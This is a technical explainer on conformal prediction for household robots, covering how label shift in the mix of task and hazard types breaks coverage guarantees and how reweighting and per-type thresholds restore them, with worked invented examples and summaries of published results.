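# Label shift and changing task mixtures in conformal calibration for household robots

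## Why a robot's error guarantee depends on its mix of tasks

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the correct one with at least a probability the user chooses in advance. In robotics, it helps decide when a machine may act on its own. When a household robot receives an instruction or an image of a scene, a model assigns a confidence to every possible answer, and the method removes those below a threshold. If exactly one answer remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

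The threshold comes from calibration data, which are labelled episodes that the developers collected before deployment. These episodes include different types of hazard, object and instruction, such as hot pans and vague requests, and the proportions of the types make up the mix. The guarantee holds for the mix in the calibration data. In a home with a different mix, the error rate can be much higher, even if the robot handles each type as well as it did during calibration.

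### How split conformal prediction sets the threshold

Most robot planners that use the method rely on its simplest version, split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces this version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-authors. It is called "split" because developers fit the model on one part of the data and set the threshold on the other. With a ready-made language model, they need only the second part. The procedure then has three steps.

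1. For each of the n calibration episodes, compute a nonconformity score, a number that is high when the model gave little confidence to the correct answer. One minus the confidence is a common choice.
2. Choose a tolerable miss rate α, sort the scores from low to high, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. For a new episode, compute the score of every possible answer and keep those at or below the threshold. They form the prediction set.

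With 400 episodes and α = 0.15, the product is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score. If that score were 0.80, the prediction set would include every answer with a confidence of at least 0.20. The rule fails when the calibration set is very small. With eight episodes and α = 0.10, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of only eight scores, so the only safe prediction set is one that contains every answer.

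Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer, and the miss rate is one minus coverage. The guarantee is that coverage is at least 1−α. To prove it, we rank the score of the new episode's correct answer among the n calibration scores. If every order of these n+1 scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to land at any rank, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n+1). Setting k to ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ makes this probability at least 1−α. This argument holds regardless of the model's quality, but a bad model produces high scores, which lead to a high threshold and large prediction sets, so the robot asks for help often.

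The argument requires the calibration and test episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from a single distribution (i.i.d. draws) are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. But suppose that one in ten calibration episodes involved a poison, while four in ten episodes in the home do. If poisons tend to get high scores, the new episode is more likely to land at a high rank, and k/(n+1) is no longer a valid lower bound. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to flag failing robot arms, also lists changes in surroundings and operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment.

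The guarantee is also an average over both the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn and the task types. Because calibration sets vary, a particular robot can end up somewhat above or below its target. For 400 episodes and a 15% miss rate, the standard deviation of this effect is about 1.8 percentage points, and more calibration data shrinks it. More data of the same kind does not remove differences in coverage between types. Split conformal prediction controls only overall coverage, which the literature calls marginal coverage, and not per-type coverage, which it calls class-conditional coverage.

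### KnowNo and its successors

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) brought conformal prediction to language-based robot planning with a system named KnowNo. In its opening example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal, and the robot may start a fire if it guesses.

KnowNo turns the choice of the next action into a multiple-choice question. A language model receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four different candidate plans. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. The model then answers with one letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. KnowNo uses letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, which would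 distort comparisons between short and long plans.

The rest follows the three steps above. The nonconformity score is one minus the confidence in the correct letter. The calibration data consist of 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step ones. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold a little, so that the target holds with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set. If the prediction set has one member, the robot executes that plan. If it has more, a person picks the right plan from the set, or halts the robot if the right plan is missing. Provided that people answer faithfully and the robot can physically carry out its plan, the robot fails only when the set omits the correct plan, so the coverage guarantee becomes a guarantee of task completion. The second assumption did not always hold in the kitchen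 trials, which had a target of 85%. The planning succeeded in 87% of cases, but the robot completed the whole task in only 76%.

In a task with several steps, what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did earlier, so the steps of an episode are not exchangeable with each other. KnowNo therefore treats the whole episode as a single data point, whose score is one minus the lowest confidence that any correct action in it received. At run time the robot applies the same threshold at each step, and the complete correct sequence is kept exactly when every correct action in it meets the threshold. On a food-sorting task with a 75% target, the robot completed 74% of 50 hardware trials. The mix of tasks matters here because a longer episode has more chances for one low confidence, so task types with many steps will probably have higher scores than short ones, even when the model is equally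 good at each step.

Ren and colleagues studied three types of ambiguous instruction in a simulated tabletop with coloured blocks and bowls: attribute (calling a bowl a "receptacle"), numeric ("a few blocks") and spatial ("next to the green bowl", without naming the side). Each type had its own distribution of scenarios, calibration data from that distribution, and 200 trials. They never applied a threshold from one mix to another, so the experiments did not test the effect of a changed mix. But the types differed widely. At the same 85% target, the robot asked for help in 18% of attribute cases, 69% of spatial cases and 79% of numeric cases. A threshold from attribute cases alone would probably be far too strict for the other two types and would reject many correct plans.

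The kitchen experiments combined seven types of instruction, including plain, spatially ambiguous and unsafe requests. Both the calibration and test scenarios came from a uniform distribution over these types. This is a reasonable design for an experiment, but no actual household is likely to have this mix, since about one instruction in seven would be unsafe.

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, came closer to testing this question. They calibrated KnowNo on 400 mixed kitchen scenarios with an 85% target, then tested it on sets with the same mix, only unambiguous instructions, only ambiguous ones, and unseen objects and instructions. They counted a success when the prediction set contained what the user wanted, so their success rate measures coverage.

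| Test set | Success, GPT-3.5 | Help, GPT-3.5 | Success, GPT-4 | Help, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix (200) | 83.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 72.0% |
| Only unambiguous (200) | 90.5% | 67.0% | 95.0% | 36.5% |
| Only ambiguous (200) | 84.5% | 86.5% | 93.5% | 85.5% |
| Novel objects and instructions (100) | 80.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 61.0% |

Coverage changes with the composition of the test set, and it can rise. The robot then asks needless questions. With GPT-3.5, it asked for help in two thirds of the cases where the instruction was unambiguous. Yet a changed mix alone cannot explain the GPT-4 columns. If the original test set were a blend of the same ambiguous and unambiguous scenarios, its success rate would have to lie between 93.5% and 95.0%. It is about ten points below both, while the sampling error for 200 scenarios is two to three points. The special sets must therefore differ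 from the original in what the scenarios contain, as well as in their proportions. Liang and colleagues mention covariate shift and concept shift, but they did not correct the threshold for either.

Their results also illustrate that coverage does not measure how often prediction sets include unsafe options. On a safety-oriented version of the benchmark, KnowNo with GPT-4 had similar success rates on the full test set (84.5%) and on a set with only safety-critical scenarios (83.0%), but the share of prediction sets that included an unsafe option was 7% on the full set and 64% on the safety-critical one.

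Later planners have kept the original assumption that calibration and test missions are i.i.d. draws from one distribution. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) made this assumption and fine-tuned a language model to produce smaller prediction sets. Their missions came in equal shares from four categories, ranging from walking to an object to placing one object next to another. They also tested the robot outside the calibration distribution, in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars in place of keys, balls, boxes and doors. Coverage over 80 missions was 98.1%, against a target of 95%. This result is encouraging but limited, because the missions still belonged to the same four categories. Coverage had also been 98.7% under the original conditions, so a shift could have lowered it by up to 3.7 points without missing the target.

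Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, added a third option besides acting and asking. The robot can request retraining when it concludes that none of its candidate motions will work. They also use one score per episode and require calibration examples from the same distribution as the test domain. *CompCPZ* (2026), a method for language-guided manipulation, applies the rank rule to each family of basic operations with calibration draws from that family, so it already uses a form of separate thresholds. Its guarantee also applies to a fresh draw from the distribution that supplied the calibration data.

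### What the label is for a robot

Statisticians usually study changing mixes for classifiers, which predict a label y (say, a disease) from an input x (say, an image). Here the mix is the frequency of each label, written p(y) in the calibration data and q(y) where the classifier is used.

For a planner like KnowNo, y can't usefully stand for the formal label. That label is the letter of the correct plan, and the software shuffles the letters, so the correct plan is A about as often in one home as in the next, whatever people ask for. A developer who compared letter frequencies before and after deployment would find no change, make no correction, and keep the wrong threshold. y has to stand for the type of episode, because the frequency of each type does vary between homes. The type covers whether the instruction is vague or precise, whether the object is a sponge or a knife, and which hazard,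 if any, the scene contains.

A hazard recogniser has to name the hazard, so the type of hazard is also the correct answer. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether vision-language models detect unsafe robot actions in homes, and sorts risks into four levels by the injury or damage they could cause. *HomeGuard* (2026) presents a recogniser for risks that arise from the context of a household task, and scores it both on the risks it finds and on the safe scenes it wrongly flags. Scores like these are averages over the hazards in the benchmark, so they also depend on its mix.

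For a planner, the task type (such as "spatially ambiguous") is different from the answer (such as "put the block to the left of the bowl"). Label-shift theory still applies if, within each type, the distribution of everything else in the episode stays the same, including the correct plan and its score. This condition is stronger than it may appear, and whether it holds depends on how finely the developer divides tasks into types.

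### Three ways in which a home can differ

Label shift means that the mix changes, so q(y) differs from p(y), while the distribution of inputs within each type, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a family stores its cleaning products on the kitchen counter during a renovation. The robot now encounters poisons far more often, but the bottles and the lighting are the same as before.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, if a family starts running the robot in the evening instead of at noon, dim images become more frequent, but the probability of a hazard given any particular image stays the same.

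In the third case, the inputs within a type change, so p(x|y) changes. For example, someone might pour drain cleaner into old lemonade bottles. Poisons may be no more common than before, but they no longer look like the poisons in the calibration data, so the recogniser's confidence in the correct answer will drop for poisons.

Label shift and covariate shift generally exclude each other, although the robot sees different images in both. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) times p(y), so if the mix changes and p(x|y) does not, the label probabilities for an unclear image have to change, whereas covariate shift assumes they stay fixed. In an invented example, an unmarked bottle appears in 5% of scenes with a poison, 1% of scenes without any hazard, and no other scenes. In a kitchen where 10% of scenes contain a poison and 70% contain no hazard, an unmarked bottle is a poison with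 probability 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.007), or about 42%. In a kitchen where both shares are 40%, the same image shows a poison with probability 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.004), or about 83%.

### A hazard recogniser in two kitchens

In an example with invented figures, a hazard recogniser sorts scenes into three types: no hazard, heat and poison. Its developers accepted a 10% miss rate and computed one threshold from calibration data with the mix p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). At that threshold, the recogniser misses 4% of the scenes without a hazard, 16% of the heat scenes and 40% of the poison scenes. The robot then moves to a home where the mix is q = (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and nothing else changes.

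| Type | Miss rate | Share in calibration, p(y) | Misses per 1,000 scenes | Share in the home, q(y) | Misses per 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.70 | 28 | 0.40 | 16 |
| Heat | 16% | 0.20 | 32 | 0.20 | 32 |
| Poison | 40% | 0.10 | 40 | 0.40 | 160 |
| All | | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 208 |

The overall miss rate rises from 10% to 20.8%, more than double what the developers promised, although the recogniser, its threshold and its performance on each type have not changed. Every miss counts equally under the guarantee, but whether one leads to an accident depends partly on what the prediction set contains. If the set for a poison scene contains only "none", the robot carries on as if the scene were safe. If it contains "none" and "heat", the robot asks a person, who may notice the bleach even though the question is about the stove.

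The calculation is an instance of a general formula. Write m(y) for the miss rate of type y at the fixed threshold, which is the probability that the score of the correct answer exceeds the threshold in an episode of that type. Under label shift m(y) does not change, because it depends only on what happens within the type. The overall miss rate in the home is then

overall miss rate = Σ q(y) · m(y),

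where the sum runs over all types. Subtracting the same sum with p(y) gives the damage done by the shift, Σ (q(y) − p(y)) · m(y). In the example, 0.30 of the mix moves from "none" to "poison", and the miss rates of these two types differ by 0.36, so the overall rate rises by 0.30 × 0.36 = 0.108.

The overall miss rate is a weighted average, so for this recogniser it stays between 4% and 40% whatever the mix. A home with few hazards, say q = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), has a miss rate of about 5.7%. The old threshold is looser than the 10% target requires in that home, so the robot may ask the family some unnecessary questions. The rare types are the dangerous ones because the calibration target hardly constrains them. A type with share p(y) can have a miss rate as high as α/p(y) without violating the overall target. For poison this is 0.10/0.10, or 100%, so the recogniser could miss every poison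 and still satisfy its guarantee, provided it missed nothing else.

A change in the mix does not affect the overall miss rate if every type has the same miss rate, because that rate factors out of the sum and the shares add up to one. For example, a recogniser that missed 10% of each type would miss 10% in any kitchen. Separate thresholds for each type are meant to equalise the miss rates. Reweighting the calibration scores by class ratios, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), allows the rates to differ and adjusts a single threshold so that their average is right for the new home.

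## Reweighting the calibration scores by class ratios

Reweighting changes how much each calibration episode counts, without changing the model or its scores. If poisons are four times as common in the home as in the calibration data, the developers give each poison episode a weight of four when they set the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, developed this method for classifiers and proved that it restores the promised coverage when the ratios are known.

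They concede that no method can guarantee anything about a new environment without some assumption about how it differs from the old one. Label shift is a natural assumption when the label causes the input. In their medical example, diseases cause symptoms, and a predictor from ordinary times may need a correction during a pandemic. The same is true in a kitchen, where a bottle of bleach causes the image of the bottle. Correcting for label shift requires only unlabelled data from the new environment and one ratio per type. Correcting for covariate shift usually requires a ratio for every possible input, which is much harder to estimate when the inputs are images.

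### From the class ratio to the threshold

Under label shift, the class ratio is enough to convert the whole calibration distribution into the home distribution:

q(x, y) = q(y) · q(x|y) = q(y) · p(x|y) = w(y) · p(y) · p(x|y) = w(y) · p(x, y).

The second equality is the label-shift assumption, and the third is the definition w(y) = q(y)/p(y). An episode of type y is therefore w(y) times as likely in the home as in the calibration data, whatever the image looks like. The reweighting works only if every type in the home also occurs in the calibration data. If the developers never recorded a gas leak, computing its ratio would require dividing by zero, and there would be no gas-leak scores to reweight.

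The weight for a new episode depends on its type y, which the robot is trying to determine from the input x. Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this problem by testing every candidate type separately.

1. Compute the nonconformity score of each of the n calibration episodes, as before, and record its type Y_i.
2. For a candidate type y, give each calibration score the mass w(Y_i) / (Σ w(Y_j) + w(y)), where the sum runs over the calibration episodes. Place the remaining mass, w(y) / (Σ w(Y_j) + w(y)), on the largest possible score.
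3. Add up the masses from the lowest score upwards. The threshold for y is the score at which the total first reaches 1−α, and y enters the prediction set if its own score is at or below that threshold.

When all ratios equal one, every score has mass 1/(n+1), and the procedure picks the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying all the ratios by the same constant changes nothing because the constant cancels, so the developers only need to know the relative sizes of the ratios.

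All candidates use the same weighted calibration scores. Their thresholds differ only because the small mass on the largest score depends on the candidate, and the differences shrink as the calibration set grows.

### Why the guarantee holds

Podkopaev and Ramdas proved that if the true ratios are known, the prediction set contains the correct type with probability at least 1−α, for any model and any α between zero and one. Like the original guarantee, this one holds on average over calibration sets and types.

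The proof replaces exchangeability with weighted exchangeability, a weaker condition that Tibshirani and co-authors introduced in 2019 to deal with covariate shift. Random variables are weighted exchangeable if their joint density is the product of one weight function for each variable and a function that doesn't depend on the order of its arguments. In this proof, the order-independent function is the product of the densities p(x, y) of all n+1 episodes, and the weight is one for each calibration episode and w(y) for the home episode.

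Suppose we mix the home episode with the n calibration episodes and forget which one it was. Under ordinary exchangeability, each of the n+1 episodes is equally likely to be the home episode. Under label shift, the probability that episode i is the home episode is proportional to w(Y_i), because the rest of the joint density is the same whichever episode we pick. In the running example, the weights are 4 for poison and 0.571 for no hazard, so a given poison episode is seven times as likely to be the home episode as a given episode without a hazard.

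The score of the home episode is therefore a draw from the n+1 scores with these probabilities. By definition, a draw from any distribution is at or below that distribution's (1−α) quantile with probability at least 1−α. The robot can't compute this quantile because the correct score of the home episode is unknown, but it can put that score's mass on the largest possible score, which can only raise the threshold. All the masses are right when the candidate being tested is the correct type. The masses for wrong candidates don't affect coverage, which depends only on whether the prediction set includes the correct type.

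In practice, developers have to estimate the ratios from unlabelled episodes, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) therefore starts from the same weighted construction but allows for a region of plausible ratios.

### The two kitchens after reweighting

In the invented example, the mix of no hazard, heat and poison changed from p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to q = (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), so the ratios q/p are 0.571, 1 and 4. To find the new threshold, we also need the distribution of scores within each type. Suppose the score has no upper limit, like minus the logarithm of the confidence, and the share of scores above a threshold t is 0.04^t for no hazard, 0.16^t for heat and 0.40^t for poison. At the old threshold, t = 1, these formulas reproduce the miss rates of 4%, 16% and 40%.

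For a large calibration set, the reweighted threshold is the value of t that solves

0.40 · 0.04^t + 0.20 · 0.16^t + 0.40 · 0.40^t = 0.10,

which is about 1.65.

| Type | Class ratio | Miss rate at t = 1 | Miss rate at t = 1.65 | Misses per 1,000 home scenes, before | Misses per 1,000 home scenes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | 4% | 0.5% | 16 | 2 |
| Heat | 1 | 16% | 4.9% | 32 | 10 |
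| Poison | 4 | 40% | 22% | 160 | 88 |
| All | | | | 208 | 100 |

The higher threshold brings the overall miss rate back to 10%, but it also lets in more wrong answers, so the robot will ask the family more questions. The recogniser still misses 22% of poisons, which account for 88 of the remaining 100 misses.

Reweighting can even raise the miss rate for rare hazards. In the earlier home with few hazards, where q = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), reweighting lowers the threshold to about 0.79. The robot then asks the family fewer questions, and the overall miss rate rises from 5.7% to the permitted 10%, but the miss rate for poisons rises from 40% to 49%. A developer who cares mainly about poisons should not accept this trade just because the overall miss rate stays within the guaranteed limit.

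Unequal weights also make the threshold less stable. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same precision. With 400 calibration episodes in the original proportions (280, 80 and 40), the average squared ratio is 2.03, so the effective sample size is 400 / 2.03, or about 197, roughly half the actual number.

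The formula ignores where the scores lie, which makes it too optimistic here. About nine of the 40 poison episodes have scores above 1.65. Each has a weight of four, so they take up about 35 of the 40 units of weight that the target allows above the threshold. One more high-scoring poison episode would move the estimated miss rate by a percentage point. Calculated directly, the standard deviation of the home's miss rate across calibration sets is about 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for the unweighted method in the original kitchen. By this measure, the 400 episodes are worth only about 116 unweighted ones. Adding poison episodes would help far more than adding scenes without hazards.

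### Tests on synthetic points, wines and molecules

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested the method on synthetic data with three types, whose mix changed from p = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) to q = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Each input was a point in a plane, scattered around its type's centre. The centres were four units apart and the standard deviation in each direction was two, so the types overlapped a lot. They used the best possible classifier for the original mix, which rules out poor training as an explanation for any loss of coverage.

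Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target coverage on the shifted data, while the reweighted version reached it with both true and estimated class ratios. The paper plots the coverage but does not give the numbers in the text. The direction of the result fits the formula for how much coverage a shift can take away. The second type's share of the mix fell by 0.4, and the shares of the other two rose by 0.2 each. A classifier tuned to the old mix favours the second type, which used to be the most common, so it probably missed the other two more often.

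The second test used real measurements from a dataset of 4,898 white wines. Only the three most common quality grades were kept, and the wines were resampled so that the mix of grades changed from p = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) to q = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). A small neural network predicted the grade from 11 features. With the true ratios, coverage closely matched the target. With estimated ratios, it was slightly lower but still better than without a correction. Each run had only about 100 calibration wines, and the ratios were 4, 1.25 and 0.2, which gives an effective sample size of about 45. It is encouraging that the method worked with so little data. But resampling by grade keeps the wines within each grade the same on average, so the test could not measure how the method performs when the label-shift assumption is wrong.

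Podkopaev and Ramdas also note that the correction hardly matters when a classifier separates the types almost perfectly, because its prediction sets then usually contain the right answer whatever the mix. Few developers could be sure that their recogniser is that accurate.

Lee, Jadamba and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in chemistry. In *Conformal Prediction for Molecular Properties under Label Shift*, they used a language model trained on molecules to predict how well 9,982 compounds dissolve in water. Solubility is continuous, so they divided its range into bins of equal width and treated each bin as a type when estimating the ratios. They then resampled the test compounds to favour low solubility, with a target coverage of 90%. They compared three estimators of the ratios. The simplest uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier predicts one type when the true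 type is another. The second is a regularised version of the first, and the third is maximum likelihood. The table gives the average coverage of the reweighted method over 1,000 trials.

| Number of bins | Confusion matrix | Regularised version | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.5% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 15 | 84.5% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 85.9% | 89.2% |
| 100 | 78.2% | 84.3% | 85.8% |

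The paper reports that all three estimators improved on ordinary conformal prediction, and concludes that reweighting restores the coverage guarantee. Its table supports a weaker conclusion, since only maximum likelihood with at most 50 bins comes within one point of the target coverage. Maximum likelihood also produced the widest intervals, averaging 5.16 units with five bins, compared with 4.35 for the confusion matrix.

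Coverage fell for every estimator as the bins became finer, probably because each bin then held fewer compounds and its ratio was harder to estimate. A robot developer who divides "poison" into bleach, drain cleaner and medicine faces a similar problem. The division makes it more plausible that behaviour within each type stays fixed, but it leaves fewer calibration episodes for estimating each ratio.

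### When the prediction set contains plans instead of types

For the hazard recogniser, every candidate answer is a type, so the robot can look up its class ratio. A planner like KnowNo outputs plans, which have no class ratio of their own. Developers can still weight the calibration scores if they do some extra labelling to tag each calibration episode with its type. Even an episode with several steps has only one score and needs one tag. But the new episode's ratio is unknown, and testing all the candidate plans does not reveal it.

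A safe solution is to assume the largest ratio of any type. Let W be the total weight of the calibration episodes, A(t) the weight of those with scores at or below t, and v the weight of the new episode. The threshold is the smallest t for which

A(t) ≥ (1−α) · (W + v).

If no calibration score satisfies this condition, the threshold is the largest possible score. Increasing v raises the right-hand side and leaves the left-hand side unchanged, so the threshold can only rise or stay the same. If v is replaced by the largest ratio, the prediction set therefore includes every plan it would have included had the robot known the type. The theorem applies to that smaller set because the weights depend only on the type, even when the answer is a plan. The larger set therefore also has coverage of at least 1−α.

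Upper bounds on candidate weights have a precedent outside robotics. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* (2026) credits Jin and co-authors with using them in 2023, in work on conclusions that hidden confounders could distort.

The effect is small in the running example. Suppose a planner has three task types with the same ratios and score distributions as the three hazards. The 400 calibration episodes have a total weight of 400, so the new episode accounts for 4/404 of the total weight, or about 1%. The threshold rises from 1.65 to about 1.74. As a result, the overall miss rate falls to 9.1%, slightly below the target, and the robot asks a few more questions than necessary.

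The method fails when one ratio is very large. If v exceeds αW/(1−α), the weights of the calibration scores cannot add up to the required total, and every prediction set contains every plan. With 400 episodes and a 10% miss rate, the limit is about 44. A type that made up 1% of the calibration data and 45% of the home's episodes would have a ratio of 45, so the robot would ask for help every time. The limit grows in proportion to the amount of calibration data.

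Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out the new episode's mass. Choi (2026) does this in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift*, but notes that the exact guarantee requires the mass and that omitting it becomes valid only as the calibration set grows. For a planner with a few hundred episodes and moderate ratios, using the largest ratio seems better, since it keeps the guarantee and adds less than one percentage point of coverage.

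### Correcting the model's own probabilities

A model trained on the old mix also carries that mix in its confidence values. It has learned that poisons are rare, so it tends to prefer "none" for an unclear bottle. If the class ratios are known, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability of type y:

new probability of y = w(y) · old probability of y / Σ w(k) · old probability of k,

where the sum runs over all types k. For the unmarked bottle in the earlier example, the probabilities in the old kitchen were 42% for poison and 58% for no hazard. Multiplying them by 4 and 0.571 gives 1.67 and 0.33, and dividing by their sum gives 83% and 17%, the same result as the direct calculation for the new kitchen.

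Correcting the probabilities is a separate step from reweighting the calibration scores. It changes the score of each answer, while reweighting changes how much each calibration episode counts towards the threshold. The theorem holds for any score function that the developers fix before calibration, so the correction isn't necessary for valid coverage, nor can it replace reweighting. It is meant to rank the answers better and so make the prediction sets smaller. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in implementing conformal prediction, because a poor score can make the sets too large to be useful. Developers who correct the probabilities must also recompute the calibration scores in the same way, or they would compare new scores with a threshold on the old scale.

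Choi tested the two steps separately on synthetic data with a known shift. The task was to predict a number, so the prediction sets were intervals, and their width corresponds to the number of answers in a robot's set. The target coverage was 90%, and the results are averages over 300 runs. In the first experiment, the model had five input features and 2,000 training examples. Under the strongest shift, the unweighted threshold covered 83.9% of cases. All the reweighted versions stayed at 90%, whether or not they used a corrected score, and the Bayes correction produced the narrowest intervals.

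The second experiment had 50 features and only 50 training examples. Reweighting again kept coverage at 90%, but this time the Bayes correction made the intervals much wider. They averaged 11.5 units, compared with 6.6 for an alternative that adjusts the model's parameters instead. The original score with a reweighted threshold, which leaves the probabilities uncorrected, did about as well as this alternative. The Bayes correction shifts each prediction in proportion to the model's uncertainty, which was large because the model had seen so few examples, and many predictions overshot.

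Podkopaev and Ramdas give a bound that suggests a similar danger for classifiers. They group inputs by the model's output and estimate how often each type occurs in each group. The Bayes correction can multiply the total error in these estimates by up to twice the largest class ratio divided by the smallest. In the kitchen example this factor is 2 × 4 / 0.571, or 14. This is the worst case, but it is a reason to check a model's probabilities before correcting them.

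On real data, the benefit was moderate. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three scores on the solubility data, all with the same reweighting. Under the strongest shift, the corrected score gave intervals averaging 4.98 units, 13% shorter than with the same model's uncorrected score and 14% shorter than with a simple error-based score. On a second dataset, on how readily compounds dissolve in fat, the reductions were only about 5%. All three scores missed the 90% coverage target on the solubility data, where coverage was 88.4% with the correction and 88.0% without it. Lee and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to errors in the ratios, which they estimated from the model's own predictions for the new compounds.

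The correction is easy to apply to a hazard recogniser, because the model already assigns a probability to each type. A planner's language model assigns probabilities to plans, so multiplying them by the ratios of task types would make no sense. The developers would first need a probability for each task type given the instruction and the scene, and a separate set of plan probabilities for each type. They could then correct the type probabilities and use them as weights to average the plan probabilities. Unless both sets of probabilities are reliable, it is probably better to reweight the threshold and leave the planner's confidence values unchanged.

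## Calibrating each type separately

Reweighting brings the overall miss rate back to its target, but in the running example the robot still misses 22% of poisons. Developers can avoid this by giving each type its own threshold, computed only from calibration episodes of that type. Every type then meets the target, so the overall miss rate does too, whatever the mix, and developers don't have to estimate class ratios. But the robot often asks more questions, and each type needs enough calibration episodes of its own.

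### One threshold per type

Statisticians call this method class-conditional or label-conditional conformal prediction. It is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which sorts the calibration data into groups and sets a threshold for each. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, credit the idea to a 2003 paper by Vovk and co-authors. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out a version for split conformal prediction, which he calls inductive conformal prediction.

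If there are n_y calibration episodes of type y, the threshold for y is the ⌈(n_y+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of their scores. For a new image, the robot compares each candidate type's score with that type's own threshold, which does not require knowing the true type.

*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (Vovk, Fedorova and colleagues, 2016) uses an equivalent form based on p-values. The p-value for a candidate type y is the number of calibration episodes of that type whose scores are at least as high as the new one, plus one, all divided by n_y+1. The prediction set includes y if its p-value is greater than α. If five of 40 poison episodes have scores at least as high as the new image's score for poison, the p-value is 6/41, or about 15%, so with α = 0.10 the set includes poison.

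The guarantee follows from the same ranking argument as before, applied within one type. Under label shift, the score of a new poison scene is exchangeable with the calibration scores for poison. As Han and colleagues state, coverage for type y is then at least 1−α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1−α+1/(n_y+1). With 40 poison episodes and α = 0.10, it lies between 90% and 92.4%. Averaging over any mix preserves the lower bound:

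overall coverage = Σ q(y) · coverage of y ≥ Σ q(y) · (1−α) = 1−α.

This holds exactly for a finite calibration set, whereas reweighting with estimated ratios reaches the target only as the amount of data grows. Han and colleagues also found that coverage stayed close to the target for every type in a controlled test of pure label shift. The argument fails if behaviour within a type changes. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) found that a separate threshold for non-toxic compounds missed its coverage targets by an average of 44 percentage points when the test molecules had unfamiliar structures.

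### Three thresholds in the two kitchens

The table below shows the thresholds that give each type a 10% miss rate in the invented example. It compares them with the single reweighted threshold of 1.65 in the home where 40% of scenes contain a poison.

| Type | Own threshold | Miss rate, reweighted | Miss rate, own threshold | Misses per 1,000 home scenes, reweighted | Misses per 1,000 home scenes, own threshold |
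|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.5% | 10% | 2 | 40 |
| Heat | 1.26 | 4.9% | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| Poison | 2.51 | 22% | 10% | 88 | 40 |
| All | | | | 100 | 100 |

Both methods miss 100 scenes in 1,000, but separate thresholds more than halve the number of missed poisons. In exchange, the robot misses more scenes of the other two types. Missing "none" means the robot rules out the correct answer in a harmless scene, which leads to a false alarm.

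Podkopaev and Ramdas define the method with a separate target miss rate α_y for each type, so developers can set lower rates for more serious hazards. Lowering α_y for poison to 5% raises its threshold to 3.27 and reduces missed poisons from 40 to 20 per 1,000 scenes. The overall miss rate is then Σ q(y) · α_y, which is 8% in this home.

When the targets differ, the overall miss rate depends on the mix again, although it cannot exceed the largest α_y. Suppose the developers compensate for the stricter poison target by allowing a 15% miss rate for harmless scenes. The overall rate is 10% in the home with many poisons, but 14.4% in the earlier home with few hazards, where q = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). To promise 10% in every home, they must keep every α_y at or below 10%.

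Which type deserves the most protection depends on the consequences of a mistake. Laghuvarapu and colleagues protected the non-toxic class in their tests of toxicity prediction for drug discovery, because they considered it the most important for later decisions. Developers of a kitchen robot would probably protect the toxic class instead.

### False alarms and larger prediction sets

A poorly recognised type needs a high threshold, which also lets it into many sets where it doesn't belong. If the score in the example is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence, the reweighted threshold admits every type with a confidence of at least 19%. With separate thresholds, the minimum confidence is 49% for "none", 28% for heat and 8% for poison. If the recogniser is 90% confident that a scene is harmless and 10% confident that it contains a poison, the robot now asks, whereas it would have carried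 on under the reweighted threshold.

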